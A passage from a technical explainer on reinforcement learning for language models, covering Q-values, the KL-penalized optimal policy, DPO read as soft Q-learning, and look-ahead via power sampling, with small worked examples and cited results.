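The example needed the lower reward of 0.8 because, with a 0/1 reward, a single round already finds a correct answer. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that this holds even when the starting policy picks every token uniformly at random. Computing that policy's Q-values and always choosing the token with the highest one gives an optimal policy, even though the random policy itself performs very poorly.

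The proof uses the fact that Q(s, a) is 0 if no correct answer begins with sa and positive otherwise, because the random policy has some chance of writing any correct answer that begins with sa. As long as a correct answer is reachable, the highest Q-value is positive, so choosing the token with that value keeps a correct answer reachable. Repeating this choice until the response ends therefore produces a correct answer. The same argument works for any policy that gives every token a positive probability, including our base model.

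With graded rewards the argument fails, because a positive Q-value no longer means that the best answer can still be reached. In the tree with the 0.8 reward, the base model's values led to B. Under the uniform policy, A has the higher value, 0.5 compared with 0.4 for B. But if BW also earned 0.8, B's value would rise to 0.8, above A's, even though the best response would still be AC.

Always choosing the token with the highest Q-value also produces the same answer every time. He and colleagues therefore propose sampling each token with probability proportional to exp(Q / ρ), where ρ is a temperature. In the original tree with 0/1 rewards, the uniform policy's Q-value is 0.5 for both A and B, so this rule picks each as the first token half the time. With ρ = 0.25, it then picks C with probability 0.982, so it finds both correct answers and rarely fails.

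The theorem is about exact values. Nobody could estimate these by sampling with a real vocabulary, because practically every random string of tokens would fail. ROVER, the training method that He and colleagues build on the theorem, starts from a trained language model and expresses the Q-function through the model's own probabilities. This is a sensible choice, but it means ROVER's benchmark results do not directly test the theorem.

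### The equation in ∇-Reasoner

*∇-Reasoner*, which refines a response by gradient descent while the model is writing it, starts from a compact version of the optimality condition. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, it reads:

π*_LLM(· | y_{≤i−1}, x) = argmax_{y_i ∈ 𝒱} E_{y_{≥i+1} ∼ π*_LLM(· | y_i, y_{≤i−1}, x)} [ r(y_{≤i−1}, y_i, y_{≥i+1} | x) ]

Here 𝒱 is the vocabulary, y_{≤i−1} is the text so far, y_i is the next token, and y_{≥i+1} is everything after it. The expectation is the average reward when the optimal policy finishes the response, which is Q*(s, y_i) in our notation.

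Taken literally, the two sides are different kinds of object. The left side is a distribution, a list with a probability for every token, and an argmax over tokens is a single token. The equation means that the optimal policy gives all its probability to the best token:

π*(a | s) = 1 if a = argmax_b Q*(s, b), and 0 otherwise

Chang and colleagues write ordinary greedy decoding in this fuller way, with the model's probability in place of Q*. The shorthand has a justification in *∇-Reasoner* because each token there is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, which is also a probability distribution that puts everything on that token. If several tokens tie for the highest Q*, the optimal policy may divide its probability among them in any way, and the equation does not specify how.

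π* appears on both sides, but the right side uses it only at longer prefixes, so the equation isn't circular. We can work out the policy backwards from the ends of the responses, as with the values.

The expectation is over π*, not the base model. A decoder that samples endings from the base model and averages their rewards estimates Q^π instead, and choosing the token with the highest average is one round of policy improvement. In the tree with the 0.8 reward, this decoder would pick B, although A is the optimal choice under the equation. The base model does not appear in the equation, and giving it a role requires an extra term in the objective, such as a KL penalty.

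### Does the recursion require backtracking?

Wang and colleagues conclude from this recursion that greedy decoding is not globally optimal, and that finding the best next token inherently requires look-ahead rollouts and backtracking. Greedy decoding does fail in our tree if "greedy" means picking the model's most probable token at each step, but the failure comes from the model's probabilities, not from the recursion. If the model had given the highest probability to B and then to C, greedy decoding would have worked.

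Backtracking does not follow from the recursion. Suppose that a decoder knows Q* exactly and always writes the token with the highest value. Then each new prefix has the same optimal value as the one before:

V*(s_{t+1}) = max_a V*(s_t a) = V*(s_t)

At the prompt, this number is the best reward any response can earn, and at the end it is the reward the finished response earns. The response is therefore optimal, and the decoder never needs to delete anything. In the tree with the 0.8 reward, V* is 1 at the prompt, after A and after AC.

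Look-ahead does require computation, because Q* depends on everything that could follow a token. A program that explores the tree branch by branch will move back and forth, and if this is what Wang and colleagues mean, the claim is reasonable. But other methods of finding the values don't need to backtrack, such as a program that works backwards from complete responses or a trained network that estimates the value of a prefix in one pass.

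Backtracking can help when the values are estimates. Suppose a decoder estimates Q*(x, A) as 0.7 and Q*(x, B) as 0.8, when the true values are 1 and 0.8. It writes B and can then earn a reward of at most 0.8 unless it deletes B and tries A.

Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true Q*. The estimate for the chosen token is at least as high as the estimate for the best token, so the chosen token's true value is at most 2ε lower. Over T tokens, the total loss is at most 2εT. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, this bound is 20, which is too loose to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1. If the reward is either 0 or 1, any ε below 0.5 causes no loss, because every token with Q* = 1 still ranks above every token with Q* = 0. A learned value function usually won't be that accurate at every prefix.

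Backtracking in this sense means deleting tokens and returning to an earlier prefix. When a reasoning model writes "wait, that is wrong" and starts a calculation again, it only adds tokens, so it moves further down the tree to a prefix that contains both the mistake and the correction.

### Why Q* is almost always 1 for a right-or-wrong answer

Because a model can correct its mistakes, Q* is much less useful than it first appears. Suppose a model has written that 7 × 8 = 54. It could still note the error, redo the multiplication and reach the right final answer. If the checker grades only the final answer, V* is 1 for every prefix that has some correct ending within the length limit. This holds however unlikely the model is to write that ending, because V* is a maximum over possible endings and doesn't depend on their probabilities. For most reasoning problems, Q* is therefore 1 for nearly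 every token until the model has almost reached the length limit or has committed to a final answer.

A decoder with an exact Q* would answer correctly, but it could first write thousands of irrelevant tokens, since a correct answer stays reachable after each one. Close to the length limit, every token that wastes more space has Q* = 0, so the decoder would then write the answer. Without a length limit, it might never finish, because postponing the answer would always keep Q* at 1.

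Q* distinguishes tokens better when later tokens cannot correct earlier ones. In the satisfiability problem of the previous section, every bit is final, so one wrong bit can lower V* from 1 to 0. The ideal process verifier that Botta and colleagues consider computes this V*.

Graded rewards also help. Astorga and colleagues' planning tasks include versions of the traveling salesman problem, where each action fixes part of a route and shorter routes score higher. Many complete routes are valid, but an early choice can rule out all the good ones, and V* drops as soon as that happens. For small problems, Astorga and colleagues use a solver to compute the best score still reachable after each candidate step, and train the model to prefer the highest-ranked steps. For larger problems the solver is too slow, so they search for good complete solutions instead.

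For ordinary right-or-wrong problems, the more informative quantity is Q^π, the chance that a particular model will succeed. This matters in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which scores each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changes the success rate of a "prover", a policy that takes over and finishes the solution. The strongest model available can be a poor prover. If it can succeed from anywhere, its success rate is the same before and after a bad step, or a step that merely restates the question, so almost every step scores about 0. A very weak prover also gives scores near 0, because it fails from everywhere.

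Our tree shows how this happens. Setlur and colleagues consider provers that sample K endings from the base model and keep the best one. If a single ending is correct with probability p, and the prover can recognize a correct answer, it fails only when all K endings are wrong. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With the original 0/1 rewards, this gives:

| Endings sampled (K) | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
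|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.936 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With K = 1, the success rates are the Q^π of the base model. As K grows, they approach Q*, and the difference between A and B disappears. The difference is largest at K = 3, so a prover somewhat stronger than the base model separates the two tokens best. Setlur and colleagues similarly found in practice that provers with K above 1, but not too large, improved the base model more. The best K depends on the problem. For a harder problem, with lower success rates after both tokens, the difference would peak at a larger K.

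### How much one token changes

The advantage of a token is the difference between its Q-value and the policy's average at that prefix:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Since Q^π(s, a) = V^π(sa), we can write this entirely in terms of prefix values:

A^π(s, a) = V^π(sa) − V^π(s)

A token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. With a 0/1 reward, this is how much the token changes the chance of success. Wang, Li and colleagues derive the identity from the fact that transitions are deterministic.

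If we add up the advantages of all the tokens in a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

Σ_t A^π(s_t, a_t) = R(x, y) − V^π(x)

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat this total as a budget of credit, fixed by the outcome and the starting value, which a training method has to divide among the tokens. Here are the exact shares for the original tree, where V^π(x) is 0.25:

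| Response | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | −0.15 | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| AW | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| BC | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.75 |
| BW | +0.35 | −0.60 | −0.25 |

The response AC is correct even though A made success less likely, because C made up for it. BW is wrong even though B was a good first token. A method such as GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit, encourages A whenever it samples AC and discourages B whenever it samples BW.

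These errors cancel when averaged over many responses. Suppose every token receives R − V^π(x) as its credit. After A, this credit is +0.75 with probability 0.1 and −0.25 with probability 0.9, so it averages −0.15, A's advantage. The shared credit for a first token is therefore correct on average but noisy. For later tokens, the average also includes what earlier tokens contributed. After A and then W, the shared credit is −0.25, of which −0.10 is W's advantage and −0.15 is A's. A's part is the same for every token that could have followed A, so it adds noise without changing which of them training favors on average.

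The advantages at each prefix average to zero under the policy. At the prompt, 0.7 × (−0.15) + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0. This restates the Bellman recursion for V^π. Before the model picks a token, the expected change in its chance of success is zero.

The identity also applies to larger units, such as a line of a derivation. The advantage of a line is the value after it minus the value before it, which equals the sum of its tokens' advantages. Setlur and colleagues use the identity this way, treating each line as one step.

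Q-values and advantages rank tokens at the same prefix identically, because they differ only by V^π(s), but they can rank tokens at different prefixes differently. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which a search keeps two partial solutions at a time. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a worse one. Ranking by Q-value keeps the first and drops the second. They argue that a search should also give some weight to the advantage, so that it explores steps that make progress. The advantage is useful for guiding exploration when the search still has time to build on a good step. But if the base model is about to finish the solution without further search, the prefix with the higher value is better by definition.

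The simple form of the identity requires deterministic transitions. When a model calls a search engine, Q^π(s, a) is an average over the possible results. The change in value from before the call to after the result is then the advantage of making the call plus the luck of getting that particular result. The luck averages to zero over many calls, but the value may rise sharply after a single call even if the query was poor.

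## The Bellman equation with a penalty for leaving the base model

The Bellman equation for Q* leaves out the base model. When developers train a language model on rewards, they usually bring it back in by maximizing

J(π) = E_π[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the base model, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

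KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the base model writes a response with probability 0.01 and the new policy always writes it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The divergence is infinite if the policy ever writes a response that has probability 0 under the base model, so under this objective a policy can only shift probability among responses the base model could already write.

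Tan and Hong (2025) warn in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that maximizing reward alone is generally not enough and can do harm. The harm is clearest with a learned reward model, which may give high scores to text unlike anything in its training data. A policy can also lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure, which is why *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) includes the penalty. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers also rely on the penalty to keep a policy's answers varied, but it counteracts the reward's pull toward a single outcome without removing it, so they have to tune β carefully. A proof checker is much harder to fool than a learned reward model, but a policy trained against one can still lose its variety and its other abilities.

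### A formula for the best policy

Without the penalty, finding the best policy means finding the best response. With the penalty, the best policy has a formula. We can call it π_β:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the base policy.

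There is also a proof without calculus, using a rearrangement from Tan and Hong. Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log [π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

If we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is 0 when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the only optimum. Any other policy has a penalized reward lower than the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π_β. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as imitating a fixed target distribution, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

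With the original 0/1 rewards and β = 0.5, the formula gives a correct answer in our tree a factor of exp(2), or about 7.39, and a wrong answer a factor of 1. Z is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7.39, or about 2.60.

| Response | Base probability | Times exp(R/β) | Divided by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.07 | 0.517 | 0.199 |
| AW | 0.63 | 0.630 | 0.243 |
| BC | 0.18 | 1.330 | 0.512 |
| BW | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.046 |

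The probability of starting with B rises from 0.30 to about 0.56, and the chance of success rises from 0.25 to about 0.71. The new policy still fails 29% of the time because avoiding those failures would cost more in penalty than it would earn in reward. We can check this against some alternatives:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
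| π_β | 0.711 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| Base model with wrong answers removed | 1 | 1.386 | 0.307 |
| Always BC | 1 | 1.715 | 0.143 |

Always writing BC never fails, but at this β it scores lower than leaving the base model alone.

### Soft values and the next token

A decoder needs probabilities for the next token, and the formula only gives them for complete responses. The missing quantity is the soft value of a prefix, the highest penalized reward that any policy can expect from there. The proof above applies from any prefix s, with the sum restricted to continuations of s, so

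V_β(s) = β log E[exp(R(x, y) / β)]

where the expectation is over continuations that the base model writes. At the prompt, this is β log Z(x). The soft value of a complete response is its reward.

Splitting each continuation into its first token and the rest, as we did for V^π, gives a recursion. With Q_β(s, a) = V_β(sa), it is

V_β(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q_β(s, a) / β)

This is the soft Bellman equation. The recursion for V^π averages over next tokens, and the one for V* takes a maximum. The soft version takes an average that favors high values, more strongly when β is small.

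The next-token rule follows from adding up π_β over all responses that share a prefix. The total for the prefix sa is proportional to its base probability times exp(V_β(sa)/β). Dividing by the same quantity for s leaves

π_β(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s)) / β)

In the tree, the soft values are 0.477 at the prompt, 0.247 after A and 0.788 after B. The rule gives B a probability of 0.3 × exp((0.788 − 0.477) / 0.5), which is again 0.56. It then gives C a probability of 0.92 after B and 0.45 after A.

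Choosing tokens this way solves the original problem exactly, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and the penalty on a whole response therefore splits into one penalty per token. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that any two of the optimal policy, the soft Q-function and the soft value determine the third. Training methods such as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) and *Advantage Matching* (2026) build on these relations.

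The soft value is easier to estimate than Q* in one respect, because it needs only endings from the base model and not from the optimal policy. With a 0/1 reward, the soft value even reduces to a function of the base model's chance of success:

V_β(s) = β log (1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) V^π(s)), where π is the base model

That chance is still hard to estimate when success is very rare. With graded rewards and a small β, a few unusually good endings can also dominate the average, so an estimate from a modest number of samples may be far too low.

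### Strong and weak penalties

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as lying between two familiar quantities. As β grows, it approaches the base model's expected reward, and as β shrinks, it approaches the highest reward available. The best policy changes along with it:

| β | Probability of B first | Chance of success | Soft value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
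| 5 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.9999 | 0.86 |
| Near 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |

With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). In the tree, β = 0.5 raises the odds from 1:3 to about 2.46:1. The multiplier is the same for every prompt, so a value of β that works well on easy problems can do little on hard ones. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, β = 0.5 raises its success rate only to 0.7%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 96%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for any positive β, the best policy sometimes fails if the base model does.

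The same paper splits the divergence into a part for the overall chance of success and separate parts for the changes among correct answers and among wrong ones. For a given chance of success, the policy with the smallest divergence keeps the base model's proportions within each group. This is why AC and BC keep their original ratio of 7 to 18 at every β.

As β approaches 0, wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their proportions. The result is the base model conditioned on success, and Bayes' rule gives its next-token probabilities:

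π(a | s, success) = π_ref(a | s) Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s), where π on the right is the base model

For B, this is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.25 = 0.72. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies the resulting distribution as the closest to the base model among those that always answer correctly.

This limit also handles the problem that Q* is nearly always 1 on right-or-wrong tasks. For small β, the soft Q-value of A is about 1 + β log 0.1 and that of B is about 1 + β log 0.6. Their difference vanishes as both approach 1, but the next-token rule divides it by β, so the rule still favors B by a factor of 6, the ratio of the base model's chances of success. Even a very small penalty therefore makes the decoder prefer tokens after which the base model tends to succeed.

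If β is exactly 0, by contrast, the objective is just the probability of a correct answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that this objective doesn't depend on how a policy divides that probability among correct answers. Policies that always produce AC, always produce BC or mix the two all score 1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* warns that variety can be lost even with a fixed positive β, because the objective encourages a policy to concentrate on small regions of high reward. A network that cannot match π_β exactly may therefore be less varied than the formula suggests.

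With graded rewards, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as β shrinks. If BC earns 0.8 instead of 1, B's first-token probability is 0.47 at β = 0.5, 0.26 at β = 0.1 and 0.04 at β = 0.05. Under a moderate penalty, the policy chooses B more often than the base model does. Under a weak one, it favors A, which leads to the best response. Policy improvement took two rounds to make the same switch.

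### Logits as Q-values

The next-token rule looks much like what a language model already computes. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) develop this connection to explain direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model without a separate reward model, using pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

The original derivation of DPO treats each response as a single action. It takes the expression for R in terms of π_β and inserts it into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the training loss is

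−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with both measured against the base model.

Rafailov and colleagues rework this for the token-level process and allow a reward r(s, a) at any token. They also include the base model in the Q-function:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V_β(sa)

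The last term is 0 if a completes the response. With this definition the optimal policy is

π_β(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) / β) / Σ_b exp(q(s, b) / β)

This is the temperature sampling formula, with q in place of the raw scores (logits) and β in place of τ. We can therefore interpret a model's logits as soft Q-values.

Each reward function corresponds to exactly one such q. We can compute q from r by working backward from complete responses, and recover r from q by subtracting the other two terms. To see that two different rewards cannot share the same q, we can work backward from the ends of responses to the first token where the rewards differ. The rewards after that token are the same, so the soft values after it are equal, and q must differ at that token. This proof relies on prefixes forming a tree.

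The token-level version also assigns credit. For an optimal policy,

β log [π_β(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V_β(sa) − V_β(s)

The right side is a soft version of the advantage. For our tree at β = 0.5, with the whole reward at the last token, these are the values:

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | −0.23 | +0.75 | +0.52 |
| AW | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.48 |
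| BC | +0.31 | +0.21 | +0.52 |
| BW | +0.31 | −0.79 | −0.48 |

Each total is the response's reward minus 0.48, the soft value of the prompt. The DPO loss compares only totals, so the token-level derivation leads to the same loss as the original derivation. It adds an interpretation of the individual terms, which anyone can compute from the trained and base models.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained by DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores stood out at both errors and changed little elsewhere. The evidence is a few such examples, and the researchers call it qualitative.

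They also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. For an optimal policy, β times the log-probability of a partial response equals its reward so far, plus β times its log-probability under the base model, plus the soft value of the prefix it has reached, minus a constant. Beam search with such a policy is therefore guided by a value function. On 256 test prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers attribute to over-optimization of the learned reward.

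The penalized objective also helps explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses during training. The average of β log(π / π_ref) over responses from the base model is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses typical of the base model. Their average log-probability then has to fall as the policy moves away from the base model.

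### Every model is optimal for some reward

The subtitle of *From r to Q* is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", and the claim is true of every language model. Take any model π and define

R(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Then π_ref(y | x) exp(R/β) equals π(y | x), so Z is 1 and π is the optimal policy for this reward. This requires the base model to give some probability to everything that π can write. The argument also works for a network with random weights.

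In our tree, the base model is optimal for a reward of 0 on every response. A policy that writes AW 97% of the time and each of the other responses 1% of the time is also optimal, for a reward of about 0.22 on AW and −1.45 on BC. The one-to-one map guarantees that such a reward exists, but not that it favors correct answers. Whether a model's logits reflect the reward we want depends on what its training data measured and how closely training approached the optimum.

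We also can't read Q-values directly off the logits. Adding 5 to every logit at one prefix leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but raises all the Q-values there and changes the corresponding reward function. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the reward functions produced by such shifts all lead to the same preferences between complete responses. But comparing a logit at one prefix with a logit at another doesn't tell us which prefix is more promising.

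### Converting between whole responses and next tokens

The formula for π_β defines an energy-based model, which gives each complete response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) discussed these models alongside next-token models, which it described as policies. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact correspondence between the two kinds of model using only the chain rule of probability.

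We convert a whole-response model into a next-token model by adding up the probabilities of all responses that share a prefix, then dividing each prefix's total by the total for the prefix one token shorter. In the tree at β = 0.5, the responses that start with B have probabilities 0.512 and 0.046, which add up to 0.558, so the probability of C after B is 0.512/0.558, or 0.92. We got the same numbers from soft values because the soft Bellman equation computes the same sums in logarithms. To convert back, we multiply the next-token probabilities. Blondel and colleagues set β to 1, which is just as general because we can divide the reward by β beforehand.

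With V tokens in the vocabulary and T positions, computing the score of a whole response from next-token probabilities takes on the order of V × T operations. Computing next-token probabilities from whole-response scores takes on the order of V^T, because the sums cover every possible response. Developers therefore train a policy even though they have a formula for the best one. Training searches for a next-token model close to π_β without computing those sums.

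Sampling from π_β can take much less computation than converting it. With a 0/1 reward, we can sample a response from the base model, keep it if it is correct, keep it with probability exp(−1/β) if it is wrong, and otherwise try again. In the tree at β = 0.5, this takes about 2.8 attempts on average. As β approaches 0, the average approaches 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of success, so the method is practical only for prompts that the base model already solves fairly often.

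A trained network will only approximate the correct logits. Blondel and colleagues prove that if no logit is off by more than ε, the divergence between the network's distribution and the target is at most 2Tε for a sequence of T tokens. Each token's log-probability can change by at most 2ε, with up to ε from its own logit and up to ε from the normalization, and these changes add up over the sequence. For ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which is too large to guarantee much. The similar bound for errors in Q* gives the same value.

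For small errors, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives a tighter bound. It limits the divergence at each token to ε²/2, so the total is at most Tε²/2, or 0.05 in the same example. A weak penalty makes a small bound harder to achieve, because the logits contain soft values divided by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the soft values becomes an error of 0.1 in the logits, and the bound rises to 5. Both bounds depend on the largest error at any prefix, including prefixes that the policy almost never reaches.

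A transformer can make the error arbitrarily small, although the known proof needs the network's width to grow with the vocabulary. The proof doesn't show whether training finds such a network. That question matters for whether next-token prediction can look ahead, because the correct logits have to account for every possible continuation using only the text so far.

Blondel and colleagues tested the correspondence in two settings small enough to check every sequence. One had 8 tokens and 4 positions (4,096 sequences), and the other had 4 tokens and 8 positions (65,536 sequences). The transformers had either 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. A next-token model and a whole-response model fitted to the same distribution reached the same minimum loss, with very similar loss curves. The whole-response model's converted scores also matched the next-token logits, except when the target put nearly all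 its probability on one sequence. In that case, the two distributions still agreed but the logits differed, because large changes in a logit barely affect a token's probability once it is close to 1. The researchers chose all the target distributions themselves, so the experiments did not test how well training on a reward approaches π_β.

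## Whether next-token prediction can look ahead

Text generation can look ahead either because the decoder explores possible continuations before choosing a token or because the model's next-token probabilities already reflect them. A decoder that knows Q*, for example, doesn't need to explore continuations. To assess the claim that next-token prediction cannot plan, we therefore need to know whether it refers to the decoding rule or the model.

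### Greedy choice and beam search

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove three results about decision rules for an agent in a deterministic environment, where every action available in a state has a score. They don't assume that the scores reflect later rewards.

The first result concerns an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. If the score rates action a above action b at some state, then for any M there is an environment in which this agent earns 0 while another policy earns at least M. For example, a could lead to a dead end and b to the reward. The second result concerns beam search that keeps the B partial paths with the highest total scores. For any B, there are environments and scores that make the beam drop the only good path after the first step. With B = 5, this happens when five actions that lead to dead ends outscore the right first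 action.

According to the third result, in some environments an agent that looks one step ahead, by trying each action and seeing the resulting reward, does as well as possible. Every agent that relies on the scores alone earns 0 in those environments.

These are worst-case results for environments built to make the scores misleading, so they don't show how misleading a trained language model's probabilities are. The third result also requires a reward that can be observed after one step. An outcome reward is 0 for every token except the last, so looking one step ahead provides no information until the response is nearly finished, unless the decoder also has an estimate of each prefix's value.

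In the same paper's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by following links through a database of facts. Greedy choice and beam search often took a first link that looked promising but led to nothing useful, and they rarely recovered. Greedy choice, beam search and look-ahead performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first link, and all three failed when the researchers forced a misleading one.

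A wider beam can only prevent the search from dropping good paths too early. In our worked tree, a beam of width 2 keeps both A and B, so it drops nothing after the first token. It still returns AW, which is the most probable response but an incorrect one.

### The most probable response and the best response

The most probable response is the right target only for some goals. In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) study this for a model whose next-token probabilities match the true distribution exactly. If the goal is to reproduce a reference answer word for word, the best output is the most probable complete response, and a decoder that sometimes writes anything else does worse. If the goal is to produce text with the same variety as the true distribution, ordinary random sampling is optimal, and a deterministic decoder has an infinite loss because it gives probability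 0 to texts that do occur.

For the first goal, Trauger and Tewari prove that no polynomial-time decoder is optimal for every distribution. They also simulated decoders that repeatedly find the most probable next K tokens and write only the first. The tests used small random Markov chains, where each token depends only on the previous one. The decoders did better at matching the whole reference answer than at getting as many individual tokens right as possible. When the goal was to get individual tokens right, they missed the best output about 10% of the time, even when the sequences were short and the probabilities strongly favored a few tokens.

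Reasoning problems don't quite fit either goal, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose that correct responses have a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and that the most probable wrong response has a probability of 0.01. Each correct wording has a probability of only 0.0006, so a perfect search for the most probable response would return the wrong one, even though random sampling would be correct 60% of the time.

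In machine translation, for example, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne ran an exact search for the most probable translation of each sentence in an English–German test set (*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, 2019). This was feasible because adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search usually missed the most probable translation, even when it kept 100 partial translations at each step, and it produced better translations as a result. Exact search exposed the model's bias toward short outputs, which beam search's errors had hidden.

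### Power sampling

Despite such failures, a response's probability can be a useful guide to its quality. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from what they call the power distribution:

π_α(y | x) = π(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ π(y′ | x)^α

For α above 1, this sharpens the model's distribution over complete responses. If one response is twice as probable as another, α = 4 makes it 16 times as probable. The method needs no verifier and no training.

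Lowering the temperature to 1/α may look like the same thing, since it raises each next-token probability to the power α. But the decoder then rescales the probabilities at every token so that they add up to 1, while the power distribution rescales only once, over complete responses, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains. An example from Karan and Du, rescaled here so that its probabilities add up to 1, has three possible responses: ab with probability 0.44, and ba and bb with probability 0.28 each. These are the chances of each first token with α = 2:

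| Method | First token a | First token b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Power distribution | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The lower temperature favors b because b is the more probable first token, while the power distribution favors a because a leads to the most probable complete response. For b, the lower temperature squares the sum of the two responses' probabilities, (0.28 + 0.28)², whereas the power distribution adds their squares, 0.28² + 0.28², which is half as much.

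Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction to each token. At prefix s, the power distribution gives token a a weight of

π(a | s)^α × ζ(sa), where ζ(sa) = Σ π(continuation | sa)^α

A lower temperature would use only the first factor. The second factor, ζ, is the look-ahead, and it is larger when a few continuations hold most of the probability. In the example, ζ is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. It plays the same role as the soft value in the previous section. The power distribution is the best policy under a KL penalty if the reward is β(α − 1) log π_ref(y | x), so the model's own log-probability replaces a verifier.

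Computing ζ exactly would require a sum over every continuation, so Karan and Du use a standard approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings. The program extends the response by a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare under the power distribution, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each one. It repeats the rewriting about ten times before moving on to the next block. With α = 4, this gave the following scores, where MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems and HumanEval is a set of programming problems:

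| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| After GRPO training on mathematics | 40.6% | 13.4% |

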